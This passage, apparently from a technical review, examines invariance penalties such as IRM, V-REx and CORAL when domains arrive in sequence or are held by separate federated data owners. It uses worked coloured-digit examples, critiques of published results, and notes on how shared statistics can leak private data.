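|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, b = 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.078 | 0.40 | 0.058 |
| Shape, b = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.152 | 0.75 | 0 |

With the stored risk, the penalty is larger for a model that uses shape than for one that uses colour, when it should be smaller. The stored risk came from a model that used colour, and a model that uses shape can't match it in any domain.

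Other summaries have the same problem. If CORAL compares the variance of the output b·colour, the saved value is 0.64 and the new value at b = 0.6 is 0.36, although colour has the same distribution in both domains. With Fishr, if the featuriser doubles its outputs and the classifier halves its weights, the predictions stay the same but the variance of the classifier's gradients quadruples. A saved IRMv1 gradient would be useless from the start, because it is zero at the weights where training on a domain ends.

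Replay solves this by keeping some of the old examples and running them through the current model, which gives training simultaneous access to a small sample of each earlier domain. At b = 0.6, replayed images from the 90% domain give an IRMv1 gradient of −0.24 and a penalty of 0.058, so the comparison works again. The sample has to be large enough to measure the correlation between colour and label, which differs by 0.2 between the domains. The standard error of that measurement is 0.06 with 100 stored images and 0.12 with 25. A network may also memorise a small set of stored examples, and some data owners don't allow anyone to keep examples.

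Standard continual learning methods don't solve the problem, because they are designed to prevent forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, points out that if those weights encode a shortcut, EWC protects it. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores examples and blocks updates that would raise the loss on them. But switching from colour to shape raises the risk in the 90% domain from 0.36 to 0.75, so GEM would block the change we want.

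### Carrying a distribution over weights from one domain to the next

Alesiani and colleagues wanted to avoid replay, partly because it is hard to know in advance how many examples to keep. Their method, continual IRM, stores a probability distribution over the model's weights instead. By Bayes' rule, the distribution after t domains is proportional to the distribution after t − 1 domains multiplied by the likelihood of the new data. The old posterior therefore becomes the new prior. The exact distribution is intractable for a network, so Alesiani and colleagues approximate it with a simpler distribution q, which they find by solving

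q_t = the q that minimises E_q[R_t(θ)] + β · KL(q ‖ q_{t−1})

The first term is the average risk in the current domain for weights drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q log(q/p), which grows as q moves away from the previous distribution p. If the distributions are Gaussian, the trainer has to save only a mean and a variance for each weight.

This update preserves earlier knowledge but does not favour invariance. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer as fitting all the data at once. In the colour model, with equal amounts of data and a flat initial prior, the distribution is centred on 0.8 after the first domain and on 0.7, the ERM solution, after the second.

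A model has to be constrained to learn invariant features. IRMv1 only penalises non-zero gradients with respect to the classifier, while Alesiani and colleagues try to make these gradients exactly zero in every domain. When domains arrive in sequence, however, their method can check the gradient only in the current domain.

The running example suggests this isn't enough. After the 90% domain, the best weights are 0.21 on shape and 0.71 on colour. The weights that satisfy the gradient condition in the 80% domain form an ellipse. The point on it closest to the old weights is about (0.18, 0.59), and the point with the lowest risk is (0.35, 0.49). (Distance replaces the divergence here, which is correct for Gaussians with the same fixed variance in every direction.) Any compromise between these two points gives colour the larger weight.

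They solve the constrained problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which breaks it into small updates and keeps a running total of how much the solution violates each constraint. When all the domains are available, each round goes as follows.

1. In each domain e, update a local copy ωₑ of the classifier's parameters. The update lowers the domain's objective plus two penalties, one on the copy's distance from the shared classifier ω and one on the size of its gradient.
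2. Set ω to the average of the local copies, corrected by the running totals uₑ.
3. Add the remaining disagreement, ωₑ − ω, to uₑ.
4. Add the remaining gradient to a second running total, vₑ.

If a violation persists, the totals grow, which increases the pressure to remove it in the next round. An outer loop updates the featuriser. The sequential version has only one local copy at a time, and step 2 averages it with the final copy from the previous domain.

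### The projection argument

Alesiani and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect invariance from sequential updates. KL(q ‖ p) is infinite if q gives any probability to weights that have zero probability under p, so minimising it over a family of distributions gives a q confined to weights that are possible under both p and the family. If training repeats this minimisation for each domain, only weights that are possible in every domain keep a nonzero probability.

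The idea works when each distribution gives zero probability to the models that fail the gradient condition in its domain. Suppose there are three candidate models: shape at b = 0.5, colour at b = 0.8 and colour at b = 0.6. The first and second satisfy the condition in the 90% domain, and the first and third satisfy it in the 80% domain. If the first distribution gives some probability to both of its allowed models and none to the third, the second projection leaves only the shape model.

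But the experiments use Gaussian distributions, whose density is positive everywhere, so all weights are possible in every domain and the theorem excludes none of them. A Gaussian also has a single peak, so after the first domain it can't stay centred on both the model that uses colour and the one that uses shape. It will settle near the colour model, which has the lower risk. The theorem is correct, but it gives no reason to expect this method to find invariant features.

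### Results on the coloured digits

The main experiment trained a small network on two domains of Coloured MNIST in turn, with 1,000 images from each. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones. The label noise and colour rates were the same as in the original task. C-BVIRM is the ADMM method. C-VIRMv1 and C-VIRMG combine the same Bayesian update with the IRMv1 penalty and with IRM games. MER is a replay method, and VCL uses the Bayesian update without any invariance condition. The average accuracies over five runs were:

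| Method | Training domains | Reversed test domain |
|---|---|---|
| C-VIRMv1 | 51.4% | 46.0% |
| C-BVIRM | 71.3% | 29.6% |
| C-VIRMG | 69.1% | 27.9% |
| VCL | 89.3% | 24.9% |
| EWC | 87.4% | 15.7% |
| GEM | 87.4% | 15.7% |
| MER | 87.3% | 14.8% |
| IRM games | 86.3% | 12.8% |
| ERM | 86.4% | 12.7% |
| IRMv1 | 85.3% | 9.9% |

C-VIRMv1 has by far the highest test accuracy, but in both columns it is close to 50%, which is no better than guessing and far below the 75% achievable from shape alone. It beats the other methods only because they rely on colour.

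The other two versions seem to have gained in a similar way. If a model classified a fraction f of the images by colour and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be (50 + 35f)% in training and (50 − 40f)% at test. C-VIRMG's training accuracy gives f = 0.55 and a predicted test accuracy of 28.2%, close to the measured 27.9%. For C-BVIRM, the predicted test accuracy is 25.7%, about four points below the measured value. There is little sign that either network had learned to use shape.

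Alesiani and colleagues conclude from the 46.0% that their model does not rely exclusively on colour. That is true, but random guessing would not rely on colour either. They also cite the comparison of C-VIRMv1 and C-BVIRM as evidence that ADMM is effective, although the ADMM version scored 16 points lower at test. More domains did not help C-VIRMv1, which scored 47.1% with six and 31.0% with ten. On three other sets of coloured images, it scored between 45.9% and 48.2%.

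These figures may even overstate how well the methods perform, since Alesiani and colleagues used accuracy in the test domain to choose the settings. The baseline results also need checking, because EWC and GEM have identical averages and standard deviations in this test, and VCL scored exactly 24.9% on all four sets of images.

The strength of the prior may explain why C-VIRMv1 learned so little. Bayes' rule sums the log-likelihoods of the examples, but the objective above averages their losses. With 1,000 images and β = 1, the divergence term is 1,000 times as strong as Bayes' rule implies, which could keep the network close to its starting point. When both domains were available at once, C-VIRMv1 reached 71.0% in training and 66.6% at test, about the same as IRMv1. The listed prior weight for those experiments is only 10⁻⁶, and they used 50,000 images in total, so the failure under sequential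 access may have several causes.

### Splitting a single domain into groups

The same paper contains a more successful way to train on one domain. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), a 2020 method by Creager and colleagues, first trains an ordinary model, then divides the examples into artificial domains chosen to make the IRM penalty for this model as large as possible.

On the coloured digits, the ordinary model relies on colour, so the best split puts the images where colour agrees with the label in one group and the images where it disagrees in the other. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups, because its errors are independent of colour's. IRMv1 can then reject colour without a second domain.

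| Images from one domain | IRMv1 | IRMv1 with EIIL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| 10,000 | 10.1% | 42.9% |
| 50,000 | 9.7% | 67.2% |

These are accuracies in the reversed test domain. With 50,000 images, EIIL did as well as IRMv1 with two real domains. EIIL seems well suited to sequential access, since it could split each domain while that domain's data are available, but Alesiani and colleagues did not report using it to train on a sequence of domains.

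Instead of using information about domains, EIIL assumes that the first model relies on the shortcut. In the two-bit task, where shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and colour 80%, the first model would mostly follow shape. The split would then make shape look unstable, and IRMv1 could reject shape instead of colour.

### Penalties combined with replay

Lesort tested replay-based versions of several methods in 2022. He divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into two groups and trained on a sequence of ten tasks. In each task, a small coloured square in the image indicated the group, and the colours changed from task to task. The test images had no squares. Each method could replay 100 stored images per class.

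When every training image had a square, group DRO and two other methods did better than plain replay, but IRM did poorly. All the methods averaged below 70%, whereas a network trained without the squares reached 96.7%. When 75% or fewer of the images had a square, plain replay and ordinary sequential training did best. The photographs also contained useful features in every task, so training would push a network to learn them when it could not rely on the square.

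Lesort also describes features that are useful within each task but useless over the whole sequence, which he calls locally spurious. Colour is one if the first task contains only red cars and white bikes and the next contains white cars and red bikes. This problem doesn't require an unusual test domain. Training on the pooled data would show at once that colour is useless, while a model that sees one task at a time has to unlearn it later.

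The most thorough comparison of stored summaries with replay is by Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations*. They used six datasets and tested each model on a domain that came after the training sequence. In one sequence, models trained on digits rotated by 0°, 15°, 30° and 45° and were tested on digits rotated by 75°. In another, they trained on tissue images from four hospitals and were tested on images from a fifth. The settings were chosen using held-out data from the training domains only.

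Their simpler methods compare each new batch with stored summaries of the old domains. The others replay stored examples and compute the penalty at the current weights. The stores held 1,000 or 5,000 examples, depending on the dataset. Average scores in the test domains were:

| Penalty | Stored summaries | Replayed examples |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 52.3 | 63.4 |
| Fishr | 51.3 | 60.3 |
| CORAL | 53.6 | 64.7 |
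| MMD | 51.5 | 63.1 |
| AND-mask | 19.0 | 60.9 |

Ordinary sequential training scored 50.4, so stored summaries added at most about three points, which fits the stale-risk calculation above. Replay added much more, but most of the gain did not come from the penalties. ER-ACE, a replay method with no invariance penalty, scored 62.8, higher than two of the five penalties and within two points of the best.

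CORAL's lead over ER-ACE depends largely on one dataset, where the task is to predict forest type from maps and measurements. On the other five datasets, CORAL averaged 68.6 and ER-ACE 67.8. A method with access to all the training domains at once averaged 73.6 on those five, so replaying a small sample did not fully make up for losing the old data. That method also used a different penalty, which may account for part of the difference.

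A further test casts doubt on whether matching across domains helped. The replay methods include an alignment term, which keeps each old domain's statistics close to their values at the end of training on that domain. When Janetzky and colleagues removed this term on two datasets but kept the invariance penalties, the five methods averaged 52.8, compared with 52.6 for ER-ACE on the same data. With the alignment term they averaged 54.8, although Fishr did much worse with it. The term compares a domain's statistics with their own earlier values, so it works more like protection against forgetting than like a penalty on differences between domains.

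The ranking also changed when Janetzky and colleagues held out a different domain on three of the datasets. AND-mask had the best score, 59.8, and FDR, a replay method without an invariance penalty, scored 59.3. CORAL scored 57.9, slightly below ER-ACE's 58.1. Janetzky and colleagues attribute their methods' gains to learning causal mechanisms instead of shortcuts. But none of the six datasets has a known shortcut that reverses at test time, so the results can't show whether the methods avoid one.

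### Time as the domain

Data that arrive continuously may have no natural boundaries between domains. Cutting the stream into short periods gives many domains but few examples in each. In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this on Coloured MNIST by dividing the two training domains into 1,024 smaller ones while keeping the total at 50,000 images. Test accuracy fell to 50.4% for IRMv1 and 51.7% for V-REx, close to guessing.

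Each small domain has only about 49 images, so sampling noise creates a V-REx penalty even for a model that relies on shape. The noise shrinks as the predictions get closer to zero, so a strong penalty favours a model whose predictions are near zero.

Lin and colleagues' method trains one network to predict the time from the features and another to predict it from the features and the label, so it doesn't have to estimate anything separately for each period. If the relation between features and label is stable, knowing the label doesn't help to predict the time, so the method penalises any improvement from adding the label. It reached 67.2% in the same test. But it needs examples from the whole time range during training, so it handles continuous time but doesn't solve the problem of sequential access.

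Invariance may also be the wrong aim when the relation between inputs and labels drifts steadily. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) includes a test of such drift, in which two crescent-shaped groups of points rotate over time. In the paper's experiments with DistilBERT, a small language model, ERM on all past domains had an error rate of 18.5% on future data, compared with 12.7% for training on the most recent domain alone. The paper's method, which models how the data change, ranked first in nine of ten settings on real data.

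Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, are more sceptical about predicting such changes. They used only the saved weights from earlier periods, with no old data, and tried averaging the weights or extending their recent trend. The tasks included modelling news text, sorting academic papers and classifying satellite images. No method consistently beat simply using the latest model.

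Extending a trend is risky because the result can depend on the order in which the domains arrive. In the running example, if the 90% domain comes first, the colour weight falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and one more step of the same size takes it to 0.4. That extra step lowers the predictor's risk in the reversed domain from 2.32 to 1.80. If the domains arrive in the opposite order, the same rule raises the weight from 0.8 to 1.0, and the risk rises from 2.92 to 3.60.

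## Federated training: domains whose data cannot be shared

Hospitals that may not share their scans can still train a model together, usually through federated learning, if they all stay available throughout training. Nobody can directly compare images from two hospitals. In the basic algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), each round goes as follows.

1. A server sends the current model to every data owner.
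2. Each owner takes a number of gradient steps on its own data.
3. Each owner sends its new weights back.
4. The server averages them and starts the next round.

If every owner takes one plain gradient step per round, averaging the new weights has the same effect as averaging the gradients, so FedAvg is then ordinary ERM. Suppose one hospital holds the 90% domain of the running example and another the 80% domain. At b = 0.7, their gradients for the colour model are −0.2 and +0.2, which cancel, so the shared model stays at the ERM solution.

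### Splitting the penalties into local computations

A penalty does not need pooled data if each owner can compute its part of the gradient from its own data and a summary of the other domains. IRMv1 doesn't even need the summary, because the gradient of its objective is a sum of one local term per domain:

Σₑ (∇Rₑ + 2λgₑ∇gₑ)

*Towards Causal Federated Learning For Enhanced Robustness and Privacy* (2021) describes an early federated version of IRM. Data owners convert their inputs into feature vectors and send them to the server for training, although the IRM penalty does not require this.

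V-REx compares risks, so its terms are linked through the average risk R̄. The gradient of the penalty is

(2/|E|) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄)(∇Rₑ − ∇R̄) = (2/|E|) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄)∇Rₑ

The term ∇R̄ drops out because the differences Rₑ − R̄ add up to zero. The average risk R̄ is therefore the only number each owner needs from outside. With λ = 20 in the running example, a step goes as follows.

1. The server sends b = 0.7 to both hospitals.
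2. They reply with their risks, 0.37 and 0.65.
3. The server returns the average, 0.51.
4. The first hospital multiplies its gradient of −0.2 by 1 + 40(0.37 − 0.51) = −4.6, which gives 0.92. The second multiplies 0.2 by 6.6, which gives 1.32.
5. The server averages these to 1.12 and lowers b accordingly.

Training on pooled data would give the same 1.12, because the penalty for colour is 0.04b² and the ERM gradient at 0.7 is zero. The hospitals could also save one exchange by sending their risks and ordinary gradients together and leaving the multiplication to the server.

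*Semi-Variance Reduction for Fair Federated Learning* (2024) relates V-REx to penalties on the variance of owners' losses, which it uses to make a model fairer between owners. *FedeRage* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2026) likewise adds a single number per owner. It gives more weight to owners with high losses, but it never uses the negative weights that let V-REx extrapolate beyond the training domains.

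The same cancellation works for Fishr. If v is the average variance vector, the gradient of the penalty is

(2/|E|) Σₑ Jₑᵀ(vₑ − v)

where Jₑ contains the derivatives of vₑ with respect to the model's weights. An owner can compute its term once it knows v. It has to receive v first, so Fishr needs two exchanges per step.

CORAL seems to need the mean and covariance of every other domain, because it compares domains in pairs. But for squared distances,

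Σ over pairs ‖Cₑ − C_f‖² = |E| Σₑ ‖Cₑ − C̄‖²

so the average covariance matrix C̄ is enough, and the same holds for the means. In the earlier example with two features, C̄ is the identity matrix. Each domain's squared distance from it is 2, and twice their sum is 8, as before.

DANN's domain loss is an average of one loss per domain. If all data owners have a copy of the same domain classifier, each owner can compute the gradients on its own examples, reverse the sign for the featuriser, and send the results to the server. MMD with a Gaussian kernel is harder to split between owners, because no finite set of averages can exactly replace the feature vectors of individual examples.

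| Method | What an owner needs from the others | Size for PACS with a ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Nothing beyond the shared weights | 0 |
| V-REx | Average risk | 1 |
| Fishr | Average variance vector | 14,343 |
| CORAL | Average mean and covariance | About 2.1 million |
| DANN | A jointly trained domain classifier | Depends on the classifier |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Feature vectors of individual examples | 2,048 per image |

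These calculations assume that each owner holds one domain. *FedGen* (2022) points out that an owner's data may come from several domains and that only some owners may take part in a round. If both hospitals held equal amounts of the 90% and 80% data, each would report a risk of 0.51 for colour and the V-REx penalty would be zero. They could fix this by reporting a separate risk for each domain, but only if they knew which domain each image came from. The penalty is also zero in a round with one participant, because that owner's risk is the average.

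### Many local steps between exchanges

Exchanging at every step requires a lot of communication. A ResNet-50 has about 23.6 million weights, so each owner would have to send 118 billion numbers over the 5,000 steps of a DomainBed run. Palakkadavath and colleagues used 20 rounds, with ten passes through the local data in each, so each owner sent about 492 million numbers, roughly 240 times fewer. Most federated systems therefore run many local steps between exchanges, which can undo the effect of the penalties.

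IRMv1 loses the most, because its penalty on a domain is zero for a model fitted to that domain alone. If each hospital trains to convergence with both features available, the first reaches weights of 0.21 on shape and 0.71 on colour, and the second reaches 0.35 and 0.49. The server averages these to 0.28 and 0.60, almost exactly the ERM solution. Back de Luca, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning with Data Augmentation*, report that IRM suffered from sensitive gradients when they moved it to the federated setting.

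For V-REx, the outcome depends on when the owners apply the penalty. If they receive the average risk once per round and then train to convergence with that value fixed, the hospital with the 80% domain always ends at b = 0.6. The other hospital moves away from its own best value of 0.8 until its risk is close to the stale average. Back de Luca and colleagues' federated V-REx instead replaces each gradient in the formula with the owner's whole update from a round. The server can then multiply each update by a factor based on risks measured at the shared weights. In the running example, the colour weight settles at these values:

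| λ | One step per exchange | Local training with a fixed average risk | Server reweights whole updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Limit as λ grows | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |

The last column assumes the server takes small steps. It matches the exact method because, with one feature, an owner's whole update of m − b is proportional to its gradient. In a network, the update and the gradient generally point in different directions, so the match would be less close. Even then, comparing risks at the shared weights and applying the result afterwards is better than having each owner train towards an old average.

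If an owner trains DANN's domain classifier on one domain alone, it quickly learns to predict that domain for every input. For example, if the classifier starts at 50% for each of two domains and only its constant term is trained, with a learning rate of 1, it gives the owner's domain a probability of about 99% after 100 steps. The gradient it passes back to the features is then about 2% of its original size. The constant term in the other owner's copy moves equally far in the opposite direction, so averaging the two copies returns it to zero.

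The game version of IRM suits local training better. *FL Games* (2022) makes each data owner a player and needs no penalty weight. But the underlying game oscillates on the coloured digits, so someone still has to decide when to stop training.

*Invariant Federated Learning for Edge Intelligence* (2025) gives a convergence proof for a federated loss with an invariance penalty. The proof assumes that the penalised loss is convex and that the owners' data differ by no more than a fixed limit. It therefore doesn't establish convergence for IRMv1, whose penalty is not convex even in the one-feature model.

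### What the shared numbers can reveal

Even a single risk can disclose something about an owner's data. In the running example, a server that has b = 0.7 and receives a risk of 0.65 can solve R = b² − 2bm + 1 to get m = 0.6, which reveals that colour agrees with the label in 80% of that hospital's images. If there are only two hospitals, each can also work out the other's risk from the average and its own risk.

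Repeated reports can expose individuals. An image adds 0.09 to the total loss if its colour agrees with the label and 2.89 if it does not. If a hospital with 1,000 images adds one more and reports its risk again at the same weights, the server can calculate the total loss before and after and tell whether the new image's colour agrees with its label.

*FinP* (2025) argues that a server cannot reconstruct training data from single-number measures of the loss surface's curvature. That is plausible for those numbers alone, but the server also receives model updates. If an update comes from a single image, the gradient for each classifier weight is the prediction error times a feature, and the gradient for the constant term is the error itself. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the feature exactly. Larger batches and more local steps make this harder because they mix many images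 into each update. Frequent exchanges keep a penalty accurate, but they leave fewer local steps per update and so can make the updates easier to invert.

Summaries of features carry a similar risk when they cover few examples. If a hospital shares the mean features of each class and has only one patient with a rare disease, the mean for that class is that patient's feature vector. Many networks also store the means and variances of their internal features for batch normalisation. Palakkadavath and colleagues warn that attackers can use these statistics from all layers to synthesise images that resemble the training data.

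Che, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FedDAG*, accept that medical images are hard to rebuild from shared style information, but argue that regulations still forbid disclosing that information. Their system shares image generators instead.

### Three systems: FedOMG, FedAlign and latent space inversion

Recent systems try to get some benefit from the other domains without exchanging information at every step. The table gives average accuracy in the unseen domain for FedAvg and then for the new system, as measured in each system's paper. Where a paper's printed average did not match its per-domain scores, the table gives the average recalculated from those scores.

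| System | PACS | Office-Home | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedOMG | 82.2 → 88.4 | 63.5 → 70.0 | VLCS: 73.1 → 82.0 |
| FedAlign | 76.9 → 83.0 | 66.0 → 68.1 | miniDomainNet: 59.9 → 63.8; Caltech-10: 93.7 → 93.7 |
| Latent space inversion | 82.3 → 88.2 | 69.0 → 70.3 | DomainNet: 57.3 → 64.2 |

FedAvg's own accuracy on PACS varies by more than five points between papers, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

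Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Data-Free On-Server Matching Gradient*, designed FedOMG to match gradients on the server. They wanted the agreement between domains that Fish rewards, but Fish would have to pass the model from owner to owner continually. FedOMG uses only the updates that owners already send. If g is their average, the server changes the model by

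g + κ‖g‖ · u/‖u‖

where u is another weighted average of the same updates. The server chooses the weights in u to favour owners whose updates agree least with g, and κ limits the size of the correction. The best results came with κ near 0.5 and five local epochs per round. FedOMG adds no communication, although the server has to see each owner's update separately.

The formula limits what FedOMG can do about a shortcut. With κ = 0.5, the correction is always half as long as g, so the total change is zero only when g is zero. FedOMG therefore stops where FedAvg would stop with the same local training. In the running example, the hospitals' updates at b = 0.7 are +0.1 and −0.1. Gradient matching is supposed to resolve such conflicts in direction, but these updates average to zero, so the colour model does not change.

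Training a deep network can end at many different solutions, and a different path may lead to a better one. This could explain FedOMG's large gains. Its 82.0% accuracy on VLCS is 5.4 points above the best competing system in the same table, and also above the 77.5% that ERM reached on pooled data in DomainBed. The set-ups differ, but it would be surprising if a method with less access to the data did so much better, so other groups should repeat the test. Adding FedIIR, which aligns gradients during local training, lowered FedOMG's accuracy on VLCS to 77.5%.

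In *FedAlign* (Gupta, Sutar and colleagues, 2025), data owners send a server the mean and standard deviation of feature channels, which roughly describe an image's style. The server redistributes these statistics, and each owner restyles its own examples by mixing them in. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in a local image, and mean 4 and standard deviation 3 in a borrowed style. An equal mixture has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so a value of 3 in the original, one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 5.

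FedAlign's local training penalises differences between the features and predictions of an image and those of its restyled copies. The comparison uses only one owner's data, so it keeps working through many local steps. It protects against style-like changes, but there is no reason to expect it to remove other shortcuts. FedAlign's clearest gain is on PACS, where the domains are styles. On miniDomainNet it leads an earlier system, FedSR, by only 0.1 points.

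Augmentation can have a similar effect without any sharing if the owners know what varies between their domains. Back de Luca and colleagues use rotated digits as an example. Two domains with fixed angles 15° apart have no angles in common. If both owners also rotate every image by a random amount of up to 45° in either direction, the two ranges of angles overlap by five-sixths.

Latent space inversion, the method of Palakkadavath and colleagues, avoids sharing feature statistics from the whole network. It has five stages.

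1. Each owner trains a model alone and sends only the final layer, about 33,000 numbers including the statistics of one normalisation layer.
2. The server starts from random noise and adjusts it until that layer assigns it a chosen label and its mean and variance match the stored ones. This produces 200 artificial feature vectors per owner.
3. The server trains a translator that turns one owner's feature vectors into another's while keeping the class the same, and sends it to all the owners.
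4. Each owner trains its model with a penalty on the distance between its features and their translated versions.
5. The server combines the models, giving more weight to the parameters that most affect each owner's outputs.

The last two stages repeat. Because the translator preserves the class, the penalty resembles class-conditional matching. But the translator comes from the first-stage models and stays fixed while the featuriser changes, so the translator can go out of date like any stored summary.

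Most of the 5.9-point lead over FedAvg on PACS must come from differences in training other than invariance. Without the penalty or the special averaging, the same set-up reached 86.8% on PACS and 69.7% on Office-Home. The penalty alone added 1.1 and 0.2 points, and the penalty and averaging together added 1.4 and 0.7. A rival system, gPerXAN, has published scores of 87.9% and 71.0% on the two datasets, but it reached only 80.7% and 57.5% when Palakkadavath and colleagues ran its code.

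Palakkadavath and colleagues argue that the statistics of one layer are not enough to reconstruct images. But in the fifth stage, owners send their whole featuriser, a ResNet-50 with normalisation layers throughout, so the privacy argument holds only if they withhold those layers' statistics.

### A benchmark with 100 owners

Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, compared 14 methods on seven datasets of images, text and code. Earlier tests usually had one owner per domain. Bai and colleagues divided the training data among 100 owners and varied the separation of the domains, from the same mixture for every owner to as much separation as the numbers of owners and domains allowed. They chose settings on a validation domain absent from both the training and test data.

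They applied IRM, CORAL, MMD and Fish to each owner's data separately, then averaged the models as in FedAvg. This is the easiest way to use a penalty in federated learning, but it compares only the domains that a single owner holds. With one domain per owner, the penalties vanish, so the tables omit that case for most datasets. Each cell below gives three scores, in order, for pooled data, for 100 owners with the same mixture of domains, and for 100 owners with domains 90% of the way to full separation.

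| Method | PACS | iWildCam | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94 / 95 / 96 | 34 / 30 / 25 | 77 / 61 / 52 | 54 / 36 / 35 |
| IRM | 92 / 92 / 86 | 32 / 20 / 18 | 89 / 71 / 74 | 64 / 59 / 53 |
| CORAL | 93 / 92 / 86 | 33 / 19 / 16 | 85 / 81 / 78 | 59 / 52 / 46 |
| MMD | 93 / 92 / 86 | 32 / 19 / 16 | 84 / 81 / 77 | 65 / 63 / 61 |
| Fish | 94 / 65 / 35 | 35 / 18 / 15 | 88 / 14 / 7 | 67 / 42 / 34 |

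On PACS and iWildCam, where the test domains are new, FedAvg with ERM beat all four penalties. Bai and colleagues recommend FedAvg with ERM as a baseline for every future test. The four compared systems designed for federated domain generalisation did no better overall. FedDG, the best of these four according to Bai and colleagues, requires data owners to share the amplitude spectra of their images, which raises privacy concerns.

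CelebA and CivilComments differ in that their test groups also occur in training, and only the proportions change. On these datasets, IRM, CORAL and MMD still scored well above ERM in the federated runs. Bai and colleagues write that only FedDG beat ERM on CelebA in that setting, but their table contradicts this, with FedDG at 56 and CORAL at 81 when owners had the same mixture.

In a separate test on PACS with 50 rounds, the methods adapted from centralised training deteriorated sharply with more than about ten owners, even when all owners had the same mixture of domains. Two of the methods built for federated training, FedADG and FedSR, failed with more than 20. ERM and FedDG hardly changed as the number of owners grew.

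Small local datasets probably explain much of this. The training domains in PACS were cartoons and sketches, and splitting them among 100 owners leaves about 50 images each. In the nearly separated case, a typical owner of cartoons would have about 48 cartoons and three sketches. Three sketches are too few for any penalty to capture much of the difference between the domains, and the noise in such a small sample can easily do harm. An average computed across owners would use all the sketches.

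Federated training can lower performance even on domains seen in training. When Bai and colleagues tested ERM on new iWildCam pictures from the training cameras, federated training kept 87% of the centralised score if every owner had the same mixture of cameras, and 57% if the cameras were fully separated between owners. Scaffold, which corrects for differences between owners' updates, scored slightly higher than FedAvg when the cameras were nearly separated (26 against 25).

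With total computation fixed, accuracy on PACS was highest with about ten rounds of communication and fell when the owners exchanged models more often. The methods tested make no comparison between owners. Owners using V-REx or Fishr, split as described above, would have a stronger reason to exchange often, because these methods do make that comparison.

### Which methods really need pooled data

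Data owners can all evaluate the same model in the same step without moving any data. Yet papers in this field often begin by stating that centralised methods cannot work without pooled data. *Multi-Source Collaborative Style Augmentation and Domain-Invariant Learning for Federated Domain Generalization* (Wei, 2025), for example, argues that these methods need to access all the domains simultaneously and that decentralised data make this impossible. Gupta and colleagues make the more careful claim that feature-alignment methods commonly assume central access. That is true of the usual software, which draws a batch from every domain on one machine.

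Fishr needs only the variance vectors and the owners' gradients, and Fish needs a model that is passed from owner to owner. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless claim that using either objective on the server would require data there. *FedSDAF* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists SWAD among the methods that require centralised data, although SWAD averages model weights and never compares domains.

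The statement is true of Mixup when it blends images from different domains, because someone must have both images. It is nearly true of MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which needs the feature vector of each image, because an owner that refuses to share images may well refuse to share those vectors too. For IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr, CORAL and DANN, it describes only the usual implementation. Che and colleagues come closest to describing the practical difficulty. They accept that some centralised methods can run without pooling data, but argue that a method limited to one owner's data will perform worse.

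If data owners can communicate at every training step, they can reproduce the centralised update for these five methods, apart from differences in how they draw batches. Their results should then be similar to those of centralised training, which in DomainBed were rarely much better than ERM's.
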